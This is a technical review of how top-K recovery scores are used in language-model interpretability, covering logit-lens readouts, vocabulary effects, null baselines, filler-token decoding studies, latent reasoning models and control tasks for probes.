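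Yang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B and smaller Qwen and Gemma models. They found that early-layer recovery correlates with robustness within a model family, but they could not attribute the differences between families to any single design feature. Early-layer recovery may well predict robustness better than peak recovery, but it is also likely to be more sensitive to K because it is measured where the curve is still rising.

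K = 5 may not be equally strict for the three models, because their vocabularies differ in size. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 151,643 regular tokens plus 22 control tokens. For Llama, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2._model_builders* sets the vocabulary size at 128,256.

| Model | Vocabulary | Top five as a share of it | K that gives the same share as K = 5 in Llama |
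|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 256,128 | 1 in 51,226 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151,665 | 1 in 30,333 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128,256 | 1 in 25,651 | 5 |

By this measure the test is twice as strict for Gemma as for Llama, but Gemma still has the highest scores, and adjusting K would only increase its lead. Qwen's cutoff would rise by about one rank. It would catch up with Llama on ARC-Easy only if 16% of all its targets were at exactly rank 6, which is very unlikely. Vocabulary size therefore doesn't explain the order of the models, although their different tokenizers also give each model a somewhat different set of target words.

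The readout is a more serious problem for the comparison. Gemma and Llama use one table as both the input and the output matrix, while Qwen2.5-7B has two separate tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that a shared table is shaped mostly by its output role. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in models with separate tables. So decoding through the input matrix is close to an ordinary logit lens in Gemma and Llama, but a different test in Qwen. Qwen's low score could mean that it rebuilds fewer words, or that its hidden states encode them in a form that can't be decoded through its input matrix. Decoding Qwen through its output matrix as well would help separate these explanations.

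In late layers, a readout through the shared table approaches the model's next-token prediction, so in Llama's second stage a word could appear in the top five because the model predicted it from the words before it. The within-word check makes this unlikely to be the main explanation, since a word predicted in advance should appear before its own characters begin.

### Testing whether the model uses the words

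As with any probe or lens, a word that researchers can decode may play no part in the model's answer. Lincroft and colleagues add that information the model does rely on may never reach the top of the list. Yang and colleagues tested for use directly by removing words from the hidden states. At each character of a word, they subtracted the part of the hidden state that points along the word's vector w in the output matrix:

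h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

Here ⟨h, w⟩ is the inner product, which measures how strongly h points along w. If w has length 1, the formula exactly removes the part of h that lies along w. The study applied the formula at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, and recorded the model's accuracy for each starting layer.

Accuracy dropped substantially in all three models when the removal began in the early layers where words first become recoverable, and much less when it began later. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words are recoverable in the early layers, but removing words from that point on lowers accuracy substantially. Removing them after the second stage, when most words are recoverable, has little effect. Llama's answers therefore barely depend on the words in the layers where its recovery scores are highest, so a high score is not evidence that the model is using the words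 the readout finds.

The claim that the early words matter most is harder to establish with this design. Removing the words from layer 3 onward alters 26 of Llama's 28 layers, while removing them from layer 20 onward alters only nine. Some of the extra damage from starting earlier may come from altering more layers. Removing the words from a few layers at a time would be a cleaner test.

Qwen poses a further difficulty because the study finds words with the input matrix but removes them with the output matrix. If a word's two vectors are largely orthogonal, subtracting one leaves the other almost intact. Qwen's accuracy did fall, so the removed directions affect its performance, but they may not be the ones the recovery score measured.

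Attention is the mechanism by which a model moves information from one position in the text to another. In a second intervention, Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the characters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores for every model and question set. In a separate test, blocking it from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy much more than blocking it from a later one. These results fit the idea that the models assemble words early by combining their characters, but the accuracy test has the same weakness as before, because starting earlier also blocks attention in more layers.

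Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, reached a similar conclusion about timing without using a cutoff. They split single-token words into pieces and measured, near the end of the model, how closely the hidden state at the last piece resembled the one for the intact word. They then copied hidden states from a word the model had reassembled well into its run on a word it had reassembled badly, to find the layer at which the copy was enough to recover the first word. In Llama2-7B, copying at layer 2 closed 80% of the gap between the two for words split into two pieces, while words split into six pieces needed layer 6. Across twelve models, reassembly was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers.

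Kaplan and colleagues' first-place score also came from Llama2-7B, and it did not peak until layer 15. The two studies split their words differently, but the difference in timing is large, which suggests that the information needed to rebuild a word can be present many layers before the word can be recovered most reliably with the input matrix. A recovery curve may therefore begin to rise or peak later than the computation researchers want to locate, whatever K they choose.

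### What takes up the places in a top-K list

An example from Yang and colleagues illustrates what K counts. They asked a model "What is the capital of France?" one character at a time and listed its ten most likely next tokens, first normally and then with attention blocked among the letters of "France". A top-K score would work the same way on these final predictions as on words decoded from a middle layer.

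| Place | Normal run | Attention blocked within "France" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris (99.98%) | Paris (18.1%) |
| 2 | paris | Rome (16.9%) |
| 3 | Par | Berlin (11.7%) |
| 4 | París | Madrid (6.6%) |
| 5 | a scrap of punctuation | Toronto (4.7%) |
| 6 | Pari | Re |
| 7 | PARIS | Frankfurt |
| 8 | 巴黎 (Chinese for Paris) | London |
| 9 | Paris, a second token | Nairobi |
| 10 | P | Helsinki |

In the normal run, six of the ten entries are Paris in various spellings and languages, and three more are fragments of the name. The two entries that look identical are separate tokens, probably one with a leading space and one without. In the blocked run, nine of the ten entries are different cities. A cutoff of 5 therefore covers five distinct answers in the blocked run but effectively only one in the normal run.

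A recovery score counts only one exact token as a hit. If the target were "PARIS", the normal run would miss at K = 5 and hit at K = 10, even though the model has clearly identified the right city. The score therefore depends on how many near-copies rank above the target, which can differ between words and between vocabularies. Gemma's much larger vocabulary may well contain more near-copies, which would make K = 5 stricter for Gemma than its size alone suggests.

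Near-copies are a practical problem at K = 1. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a prompt from a model's hidden states by choosing the nearest token at each step. The method failed 542 times over 450 prompts. Of those failures, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, and very common words such as "and" and "of" were among the most frequent. The vectors for these tokens are so close to others that a tiny error is enough to make the method choose a neighbour. Part of that share is expected, because tokens with a leading space are also very common in English text. Still, these failures are a good reason to set K slightly above 1 when the aim is to find a word and its exact form doesn't matter.

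The same list also shows a drop in probability that would not affect a top-K score. Blocking attention within "France" cut the probability of "Paris" from 99.98% to 18.1%, with "Rome" close behind at 16.9%. "Paris" ranked first both times, so it counts as a full success at every cutoff.

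## A study in which a trend vanished at larger K: numbers decoded from filler tokens

Brauer and colleagues reported scores at five values of K, and in one task a steep downward trend at K = 1 is absent at K = 10. They study filler tokens, which are meaningless dots or counting placed between a question and the model's answer. Some models do better with filler than without it, even though they write out no working. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic reasoning tasks and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. Brauer and colleagues investigated whether the missing working could be decoded from the hidden states at the filler positions.

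The study used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. A typical prompt consists of an instruction to reply with just a number, then some solved examples, then a question such as "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?", and finally ten dots. To reach 76, the model must first retrieve silicon's atomic number, 14, which does not appear in the question. In this task, called one-fact addition, the retrieved number is the target. In two-fact addition, the model adds the atomic numbers of two elements, so there are two targets.

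### From many hidden states to one ranked list

With 50 dots, the filler region covers 53 positions. Brauer and colleagues apply the logit lens at each position in layers 30 to 60, where they consider it more reliable. That makes 1,643 hidden states for a single question. They combine them into one list by giving each token t a total score:

score(t) = sum over layers and positions of [p(t) − average p(t)]

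Here p(t) is the token's probability at one layer and position, and the average is over all examples at that layer and position. By default, only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position enter the sum. The researchers keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals and, for the addition tasks, drop any that are not numbers. They use the target's rank among the remaining tokens to decide whether it counts as a hit, or "direct match".

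Removing the words from a list of decoded tokens can move the numbers up considerably. One published list, apparently from a question about boron and neptunium (atomic numbers 5 and 93), begins with the Chinese character for boron, then "Neptune" and "filler". In that list 93 is fourth and 5 is sixth, but among numbers alone they are first and second.

Unlike a pooled recovery score, the summed score can be higher for a number that is moderately strong at 50 positions than for one that is very strong at a single position.

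Subtracting the average removes tokens that are common to every example, such as formatting, but it can also remove useful ones. When the filler is itself a count, its digits may be the numbers the researchers are looking for. The researchers also gave the 50-token lists to a second language model, acting as a judge, and asked it to guess the hidden numbers. With ten counting tokens, the subtraction lowered the score of one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by only 1.7 points when K, here the number of guesses, was 2, but by 11.5 points when K was 10.

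### One retrieved number: a fall at K = 1 and none at K = 10

The table gives DeepSeek's direct-match scores on one-fact addition for four lengths of dot filler. Each group contains 350 to 367 examples. The standard errors are √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), with n = 350.

| Dots | K = 1 | Standard error | K = 10 | Standard error | Ranks 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 2.5 | 95.7% | 1.1 | 29.7% |
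| 25 | 65.5% | 2.5 | 96.1% | 1.0 | 30.6% |
| 50 | 56.9% | 2.6 | 95.8% | 1.1 | 38.9% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 1.0 | 55.9% |

At K = 1 the score falls by 25.4 points between 10 and 100 dots, with nearly all of the fall after 25 dots. The standard error of that difference is √(2.5² + 2.6²), or about 3.6 points, so the fall is about seven times its standard error. At K = 10 the score rises by 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is no detectable trend. The 95% interval for this change runs from −2.1 to +3.7 points, which excludes a fall of more than 2.1 points.

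These standard errors treat the examples as independent, but the ten-dot group began with 500 questions drawn from at most 319 facts, so some facts must appear more than once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions can make standard errors more than three times larger. Even if they tripled here, the fall at K = 1 would still be more than twice its standard error. If the groups share questions, comparing each question with itself across groups would give a more sensitive test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such paired comparisons were several times more powerful.

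The last column shows where the number ends up in the ranking. As the filler gets longer, the target ranks first less often, but it almost always stays in the top ten, with around 4% of targets below rank 10 at every filler length.

When the target is not at the top, another part of the same calculation has usually overtaken it. Brauer and colleagues typically find the number from the prompt (62 in the silicon example), the final answer (76) or a number that is off by one. A longer filler region gives these other numbers more positions at which to build up their totals. This may well explain the trend, though the published tables include no test of this.

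In an earlier and much smaller study, *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a four-layer model to solve a number puzzle with dots in place of its written reasoning steps. By the last layer, the dot ranked first and the hidden step was often second. A recovery score over the full vocabulary would miss those steps at K = 1 and find them at K = 2.

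Both of DeepSeek's results are correct, but they measure different things. With 100 dots, the retrieved number is the strongest number in the filler region much less often than with 10 dots, but it is among the ten strongest just as often. A paper that used only K = 1 might wrongly conclude that long filler destroys the information, and one that used only K = 10 might wrongly conclude that filler length makes no difference to what the hidden states hold. The main text of Brauer and colleagues' paper reports a score of 84.8% at K = 2, pooled over nine types and lengths of filler, which shows neither the fall at K = 1 nor its disappearance at K = 10.

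All of these scores include only questions that the model answered correctly, which with ten dots was 350 of the 500. Assuming the other groups also began with 500, DeepSeek's accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% at every length, so whatever pushes the retrieved number out of first place does not seem to harm the answer. With ten dots, the K = 2 score was 80.6% on the questions it got right and 72.0% on the 150 it got wrong, so including the wrong answers could change the trend somewhat.

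### Two retrieved numbers: a gap that halves in points but not in odds

In two-fact addition, an example counts as a hit only if both numbers are in the top K. Two numbers can't share first place, so the published score at K = 1 is 0.0% for both models regardless of what either model computes. K = 2 is the strictest usable cutoff, and a hit there requires the two numbers to take the top two places.

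The next table pools six kinds of filler, with 1,460 correctly answered examples for DeepSeek and 2,053 for Kimi.

| Cutoff K | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 73.7% | 38.4 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 52.5% | 86.5% | 34.0 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 66.5% | 91.4% | 24.9 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 76.5% | 94.5% | 18.0 | 1.66 |

Kimi is ahead at every cutoff, but its lead falls from 38.4 points to 18.0 as the test becomes more lenient. Judging by the last column, this probably doesn't mean that DeepSeek nearly catches up.

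The odds of a hit are the share of hits divided by the share of misses. At K = 2, the odds are 0.737 ÷ 0.263 = 2.80 for Kimi and 0.353 ÷ 0.647 = 0.546 for DeepSeek, so Kimi's are 5.1 times as high. At K = 10, they are 17.2 and 3.26, a ratio of 5.3. The gap in log-odds is the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 1.64 at K = 2 and 1.66 at K = 10. The gap's standard error is around 0.1 even if every example is independent, so the small variations in the column mean little.

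A constant gap in log-odds shrinks in percentage points as the scores approach 100%. With a gap of 1.65, a DeepSeek score of 50% corresponds to a Kimi score of 84%, 34 points higher. If DeepSeek scores 90%, Kimi scores 98%, and the gap is 8 points. At 99%, the gap is less than one point. The narrowing in the table is about what we would expect if the difference between the models stayed the same and only the cutoff changed.

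Statisticians use a model with this property for survey answers on an ordered scale. *Modeling and Analysis of Discrete Response Data* (2021) calls it the proportional odds model, in which the ratio of two people's odds is the same wherever one divides the scale. Applied to ranks, this means that one model's odds are higher than the other's by the same factor at every K, so their curves never cross.

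Log-odds are one of several reasonable scales, and the choice of scale affects the conclusion. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that two effects can add up on one scale and appear to interact on another. On the bell-curve scale of the log-rank model, the gap between Kimi and DeepSeek narrows slightly, from 1.01 standard deviations at K = 2 to 0.88 at K = 10. But the ratio of their miss rates grows, with DeepSeek missing 2.5 times as often as Kimi at K = 2 and 4.3 times as often at K = 10. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* gives the reason for preferring a transformed scale near the limits, where a step from 0.85 to 0.95 represents a larger change than one from 0.55 to 0.65. A claim that a gap "shrinks with K" should therefore include the scale.

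The same calculation shows that closeness to the ceiling alone does not explain why the one-fact trend vanishes at K = 10. Between 10 and 100 dots, the log-odds at K = 1 fall by 1.04. An equal fall at K = 10 would have taken the score from 95.7% to about 89%, but the published score at 100 dots is 96.5%.

Between 10 and 50 dots, DeepSeek's two-fact score falls from 34.0% to 29.3% at K = 2 but rises from 63.1% to 71.5% at K = 10. The fall is about one standard error and the rise is about two, so this is weak evidence that the trend reverses at larger K.

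Comparing the models is also difficult because each is scored only on the questions it answered correctly. With ten dots, that was 244 of 1,000 for DeepSeek and 330 of 1,000 for Kimi. Both models scored higher at K = 2 on the questions they got wrong (55.4% for DeepSeek and 81.8% for Kimi) than on those they got right. When a model fails at this task, it has usually retrieved both target numbers but not formed their sum. Without the sum on the list, the targets are more likely to take the top two places. DeepSeek's score at K = 2 is therefore low partly because it added the numbers successfully.

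The misses support this reading. Of the 946 DeepSeek examples that fail at K = 2, 92.5% have the first number somewhere on the list and 77.0% have the second. When the second number is present, its median rank is 3, just outside the cutoff.

### Five numbers competing for the same places

The third task with numbers gives the model a small system of equations. One variable has a stated value, x. The model multiplies x by one constant and adds or subtracts another to get a second variable, y, then does the same with y to reach the answer. The table shows how often each number in the chain could be decoded from DeepSeek's hidden states, pooled over 1,824 examples.

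| Number in the chain | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, given in the prompt | 0% | 2% | 7% | 22% | 51% |
| x after multiplication | 3% | 11% | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| y | 55% | 82% | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| y after multiplication | 30% | 61% | 75% | 86% | 93% |
| the answer | 6% | 22% | 44% | 65% | 80% |

The order of the five numbers is the same at every cutoff, so the claim that y is the easiest to recover and x the hardest does not depend on K. Claims about whether a number is present at all are much less stable. Brauer and colleagues describe x as "barely present", citing its 21.9% score at K = 5. At K = 1, x would seem to be missing entirely, and at K = 10 it appears in half of the examples.

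The K = 1 column adds up to 94%. Only one number can rank first in each example, so a gain for one usually means a loss for another. A low score at K = 1 can mean that a number is absent or that a different number from the same calculation is stronger, and we can't tell which from the score alone. When y doesn't rank first, the top number is y after multiplication in 67% of cases, the answer in another 14%, and a number unrelated to the problem in only 5%.

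### Swapping the lists between examples

A high score at K = 10 would mean little if the same few numbers appeared on every list. Brauer and colleagues tested for this by pairing each example's target with the list from a different example that had the same task and filler. For addition, they published results from the two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results for DeepSeek with ten dots are below.

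| Task and judge | Smallest K: own list | Swapped list | K = 10: own list | Swapped list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact, Haiku | 74.6% | 0.6% | 96.6% | 4.3% |
| One-fact, Sonnet | 84.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 4.9% |
| Two-fact, Haiku | 56.1% | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| Two-fact, Sonnet | 82.4% | 0.0% | 93.0% | 0.4% |

The smallest K was 1 for one-fact addition and 2 for two-fact addition. In one-fact addition, the swapped score rose with K, as expected when the judge has more guesses, but stayed below 5%. For the system of equations, the researchers also swapped the lists without a judge, at K = 5. The score for y fell from 94.8% to 1.3%. The score for x was only 21.9% before the swap, but this was still far above its swapped score of 1.3%, so it reflects a real signal.

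These results make chance a very unlikely explanation for the high scores at K = 10. However, the addition controls use only ten dots, so they do not show whether the swapped score changes as the filler gets longer.

### Transplanting the filler

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the numbers that the logit lens finds. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each position, which later positions access through attention. They ran DeepSeek on two questions that shared their second element but not their first, and copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from one run (the donor) into the other. If those positions carry the first element's number, the model's output should move towards the donor's answer.

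The experiment used 50 dots and 405 pairs of correctly answered questions. Without a transplant, the donor's answer had a typical rank of 88 in the other question's output.

| Positions copied | Number of positions | Improvement in rank | Donor's answer comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filler | 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| Where the lens finds the first number | 12 | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The remaining filler | 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |

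The 12 selected positions account for 93% of the full transplant's effect on rank. The corresponding experiment for the second number, with 16 positions and 436 pairs, recovered 85%. This is good evidence that the lens identifies positions that matter to the answer.

The size of the effect still depends on the metric. Copying all the filler moves the donor's answer from rank 88 to rank 18, a large improvement, but at K = 10 the answer would count as a miss both before and after. If only first places count (K = 1), the transplant succeeds in 7.4% of pairs, and the 12 positions recover about 59% of that effect instead of 93%. The gains from the two parts also add up to more than the gain from copying all the filler (65 + 12 ranks against 70), because the effect does not grow in proportion to the number of positions copied.

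The choice of positions also involves a cutoff. A position qualified if, at one or more layers, the target was the top-ranked number in more than 15% of examples. Brauer and colleagues also tried thresholds of 20% and 30%, which selected fewer positions and weakened the result. They take this as a sign that each number is spread over several positions. They report the 15% setting because it includes the most positions, so the 93% comes from the most favourable of the three thresholds. The rule also requires the target to rank first, and counting a position when the target is in its top three would probably select more of the 53.

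## What the score shows when there is nothing to recover

A null score is the score the same procedure gives at the same K when the hidden states hold no information specific to the target. Like the real score, it never falls as K grows, so a null measured at K = 1 is not a valid baseline for a result at K = 10. In the swapped-list control of Brauer and colleagues, the null score rose from 0.6% at K = 1 to 4.3% at K = 10.

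### Uniform chance and the adjusted score

In the simplest null model, the readout ranks the N candidates at random. The target is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top K is K/N. At K = 10, that chance is 0.02% for GPT-J's 50,400 tokens and 50% for a list of 20 object names.

Hoyt and colleagues use this figure to rescale the score:

adjusted score = (R − K/N) ÷ (1 − K/N)

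The chance-corrected score is 1 for a perfect readout, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that does worse. At K = 10, a raw score of 75% falls to 50% on the list of 20 names but changes by less than 0.01 percentage points on the full vocabulary.

The paper also expresses the gap between the score and chance in standard deviations. For n independent targets, the standard deviation under random ranking is √(K/N × (1 − K/N) ÷ n). The paper's appendix omits the division by n, so its formula needs correcting before use. With n = 200 targets, N = 20 candidates and K = 10, the standard deviation is 3.5 points, so a score of 55% is only 1.4 standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance.

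To show the effect of list length, Hoyt and colleagues re-evaluated four models that predict missing facts, using four datasets with between 14 and 40,559 possible answers. Their published comparison uses the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 ÷ rank) with the same kind of adjustment. Before adjustment, scores tended to fall as the datasets grew. The adjustment removed this pattern, apart from somewhat erratic results on the smallest dataset. A model called TuckER had seemed to do better on Nations (14 answers) than on WN18-RR (40,559 answers), but after adjustment it did better on WN18-RR. A top-10 score on Nations would need an even larger correction, because random ranking gives 10/14, or 71%.

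The length of the list can also change within one dataset. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, studied software that matches entries between two databases. The candidates are usually the entries in the test set, so a smaller test set means a shorter list. The same model's score at K = 1 improved as the researchers shrank the test set.

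### Why this correction can't reorder layers

At a fixed K and N, the adjustment subtracts K/N from every layer's score and divides the result by 1 − K/N. This doesn't change how the layers rank, so the peak stays at the same layer. It multiplies the gaps between layers' scores by 1 ÷ (1 − K/N), which is 2 for the list of 20 at K = 10 and practically 1 for a full vocabulary. The adjustment is useful for comparing datasets or candidate lists of different lengths, but it doesn't help us judge whether a trend across layers is real.

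For that, researchers have to measure the null separately at each layer. In this invented example, the null replaces K/N in the formula.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery score | 30% | 28% |
| Null score at that layer | 28% | 3% |
| Adjusted score | 3% | 26% |

Layer 4 would get nearly all of its score even if there were no information to recover, so its slightly higher raw score is weak evidence that the information is easier to find there.

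### Common words fill the lists

A null that varies this much between layers is plausible because language models and their readouts tend to favour common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) counted how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens made up 23–25% of the text, depending on how the model splits words into tokens. The next 90 added another 16–20%, and tokens outside the top thousand accounted for only 35–40%. We can use these figures to work out how a readout would score on Wikipedia text if it ignored the hidden state and always listed the K most common tokens.

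| Cutoff K | Uniform chance, 50,000 candidates | Always listing the K commonest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 23–25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 39–45% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 60–65% |

At K = 10, the fixed list scores more than a thousand times as high as uniform chance. The difference would be much smaller in a study limited to rarer words, such as names.

Gupta and colleagues then cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used the tuned lens, the trained variant of the logit lens, to decode each layer's prediction of the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, compared with about 33% at the last. Almost 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the final layer.

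The plain logit lens gave the opposite result. In the early layers, most of its top-ranked tokens were outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers, and to there being tens of thousands of tokens in the less common group.

A lens's bias toward common tokens could create a false early onset. Suppose the tuned lens lists the same ten common tokens for every passage at layer 1, and the targets are Pythia's own final predictions, a third of which are among those ten. The score at K = 10 would be 33%, even though the list contains no information about the passage. A study that defined onset as the first layer to reach 30% would place it at layer 1. With the plain logit lens, the same hidden states might score close to zero at that layer, and the onset would come much later.

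The same preference complicates one of the paper's findings. Determiners, such as "the", first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until around layer 20. A layer that predicts "the" for almost everything will be right whenever the answer is "the". However, the order was the same when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last layer at which a token moved into rank 1, rather than the first such layer, and a temporary default to "the" is less likely to produce that result.

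They also tested whether the tuned lens creates the preference. They retrained it with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common guess in early layers. They conclude that the preference comes from the hidden states. It may still come partly from the lens, which adds a learned constant at each layer that could favour common tokens whatever the hidden state contains. In either case the same tokens would appear for an unrelated passage, so the source of the preference matters little for a null score. Scoring each list against a target from another passage, at every layer and every K, would measure the effect directly.

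### A corrected score can fall as K grows

Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, compared top-K accuracy with a word-frequency baseline at seven cutoffs. The predictor in this study fills in hidden tokens using counts of which tokens occur near each other, and ranks all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The baseline ranks them by frequency alone. Neither involves a hidden state, but the arithmetic is the same. Krishna reports the share of the baseline's errors that the predictor removes:

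share of errors removed = 1 − (1 − R) ÷ (1 − R_null) = (R − R_null) ÷ (1 − R_null)

This is Hoyt and colleagues' adjustment with the frequency baseline in place of K/N.

Accuracy never fell as K rose, and the predictor beat the baseline at every cutoff. However, the share of errors removed did not rise steadily with K. It peaked at K = 32 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it was lower at K = 32 and K = 64 than at K = 16.

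The corrected score falls when a larger K shrinks the baseline's error rate by a greater proportion than the predictor's. If the predictor scores 40% and the baseline 20%, the predictor removes a quarter of the baseline's errors. If a larger K raises the scores to 60% and 50%, it removes only a fifth. So a corrected score, unlike a raw one, can be highest at a small or intermediate K.

### Random worked solutions as a control

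Some studies look for a whole chain of numbers, and it is hard to calculate how often such a chain would turn up by chance. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used random solutions to measure this rate for latent reasoning models, which feed their final-layer hidden states back in as input instead of writing out their working. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, producing four models that each take six of these hidden steps before answering.

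The test used 1,194 arithmetic word problems with known worked solutions. In one, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded each hidden step with the output matrix and kept the top 10 tokens. They then searched backwards from the final answer, checking that the numbers used in each calculation appeared at an earlier position than its result. A solution counted as found only if the search located every step.

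For problems that the model answered correctly, the results depended heavily on what the search accepted.

| What the search accepts | Coconut with GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| The original solution only | 54% | |
| Any known valid solution | 65% | 8–17% |
| Any known valid solution, with numbers from the question supplied | 93% | 65–71% |

The paper's headline range of 65–93% comes from the last row. In that version, the search only has to find the results of the calculations. It can skip 10, 3, 5 and 8 in Carmen's problem because they are in the question. Three of the models seem to encode the results but usually not the numbers that went into them.

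For the control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps and ran the same search for them. The search found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases, even with the question's numbers supplied. Five was a sensible number because the median problem also had five valid solutions. A top-10 list is therefore too short to contain any arbitrary solution by default.

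However, the control is probably too easy to beat in the last row of the table. Supplying the question's numbers helps a genuine solution a great deal, because the solution uses those numbers, but it helps a solution borrowed from another problem only if that solution contains some of the same numbers. A stricter control would use wrong solutions built from the question's numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 for Carmen's problem.

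When given the question's numbers, the search still found a valid solution for 24–36% of the problems the models answered incorrectly. For 46.5–56.0% of these problems, the correct final answer was in the top 10 at the answer position. The top-10 lists tend to contain plausible numbers, so uniform chance, about 0.02% for GPT-2, is a poor baseline. In Carmen's problem, for example, the answer is 70, and the list also includes 80, 90 and 110. A better baseline would be how often another problem's answer appears in the list, especially an answer of similar size.

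Recovery also depends on the number of steps. With GPT-2, Coconut's recovery fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, and CODI's fell from 85% to 20%. Some decline is inevitable because longer solutions have more steps to find. But if each step were equally easy to find and independent of the others, the five-step figures would be about 97% and 67%. The much steeper fall fits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's view that the models struggle to maintain longer chains of reasoning. It was also important to match the random solutions by number of steps, because short ones are easier to find by chance.

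### Ten tokens or 90% of the probability

In three of the four models, the top 10 tokens held at least 90% of the readout's probability for the median problem. In the fourth, CODI with Llama, reaching 90% took the top 5,000. Dilgren and Wiegreffe still used K = 10 throughout for consistency.

The alternative is to fix the probability mass by including as many tokens as it takes to reach 90%, and let K vary. A target then counts as recovered unless the readout gives it very little probability. This makes the null much higher, although it may seem fairer to a model that spreads its probability widely. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,256, uniform chance rises from 0.008% at K = 10 to 3.9% at K = 5,000. The problem is worse for arithmetic, because a list of 5,000 tokens can include every whole number below 1,000. Random solutions could then appear almost as often as real ones.

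Using a fixed mass could also distort a comparison between layers. If early layers spread their probability more widely, they get longer lists and more chances of a hit. The score also depends on how confident the readout is. Doubling every logit leaves the ranking unchanged, so the score at fixed K stays the same, but it concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, which shortens the list at fixed mass.

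Fixed K is usually better for comparing layers or models, because every hidden state gets a list of the same length. Fixed mass suits a study of which candidates still have appreciable probability in the readout, but it needs a null based on the actual list lengths, which may vary between hidden states.

### Control tasks for trained probes

A trained probe can score well above K/N on useless hidden states by learning which answers are common. Ma and Rui (2026, *Where's the Plan?*) trained linear probes to predict the tokens a model would write later in a passage, and scored them by top-5 accuracy at every layer. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only token frequencies. For tokens eight places ahead, the probes did no better than this baseline at any layer in any of the three models. Each score came from about 21,000 tokens, with a margin of error of about half a point, so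 the test could have detected a small advantage.

Ma and Rui then asked whether models plan rhymes in advance. The rhyming word came, on average, about eight tokens after the end of a couplet's first line. Probes at the end of that line predicted it far better than the general-text probes predicted a token eight places ahead. That comparison is imperfect because rhyming words have different frequencies from words in general text. Their main comparison avoids this problem by using different positions in the same couplets, so the targets are the same.

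Frequency is not the only thing a probe can exploit. It may also memorise which answer goes with which word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. As *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) explains, a control task gives each word a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

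A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may have learned little from the hidden states beyond which word it was looking at.

The way researchers assign the random labels determines what the control rules out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could gain from position. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved that position's success rate. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases at the layers studied in the main text.

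*Refit the Probe* (2026) measured the null separately at each layer by shuffling labels between sequences ten times, using small models trained on tasks such as bracket matching. On bracket matching, average control accuracy stayed between 24.2% and 24.3%, with no pattern across layers, while the real probes reached 100%. A null this flat is good evidence that chance does not create the shape of a layerwise curve.

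*Learning to Read Out* (2026) did the same across 32 stages of a model's training. The probes sorted tokens into categories of meaning, and the controls used random sets of tokens matched on frequency, length and other surface features. With 20 repeats per control, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, so a stronger claim about any one stage would need more repeats.

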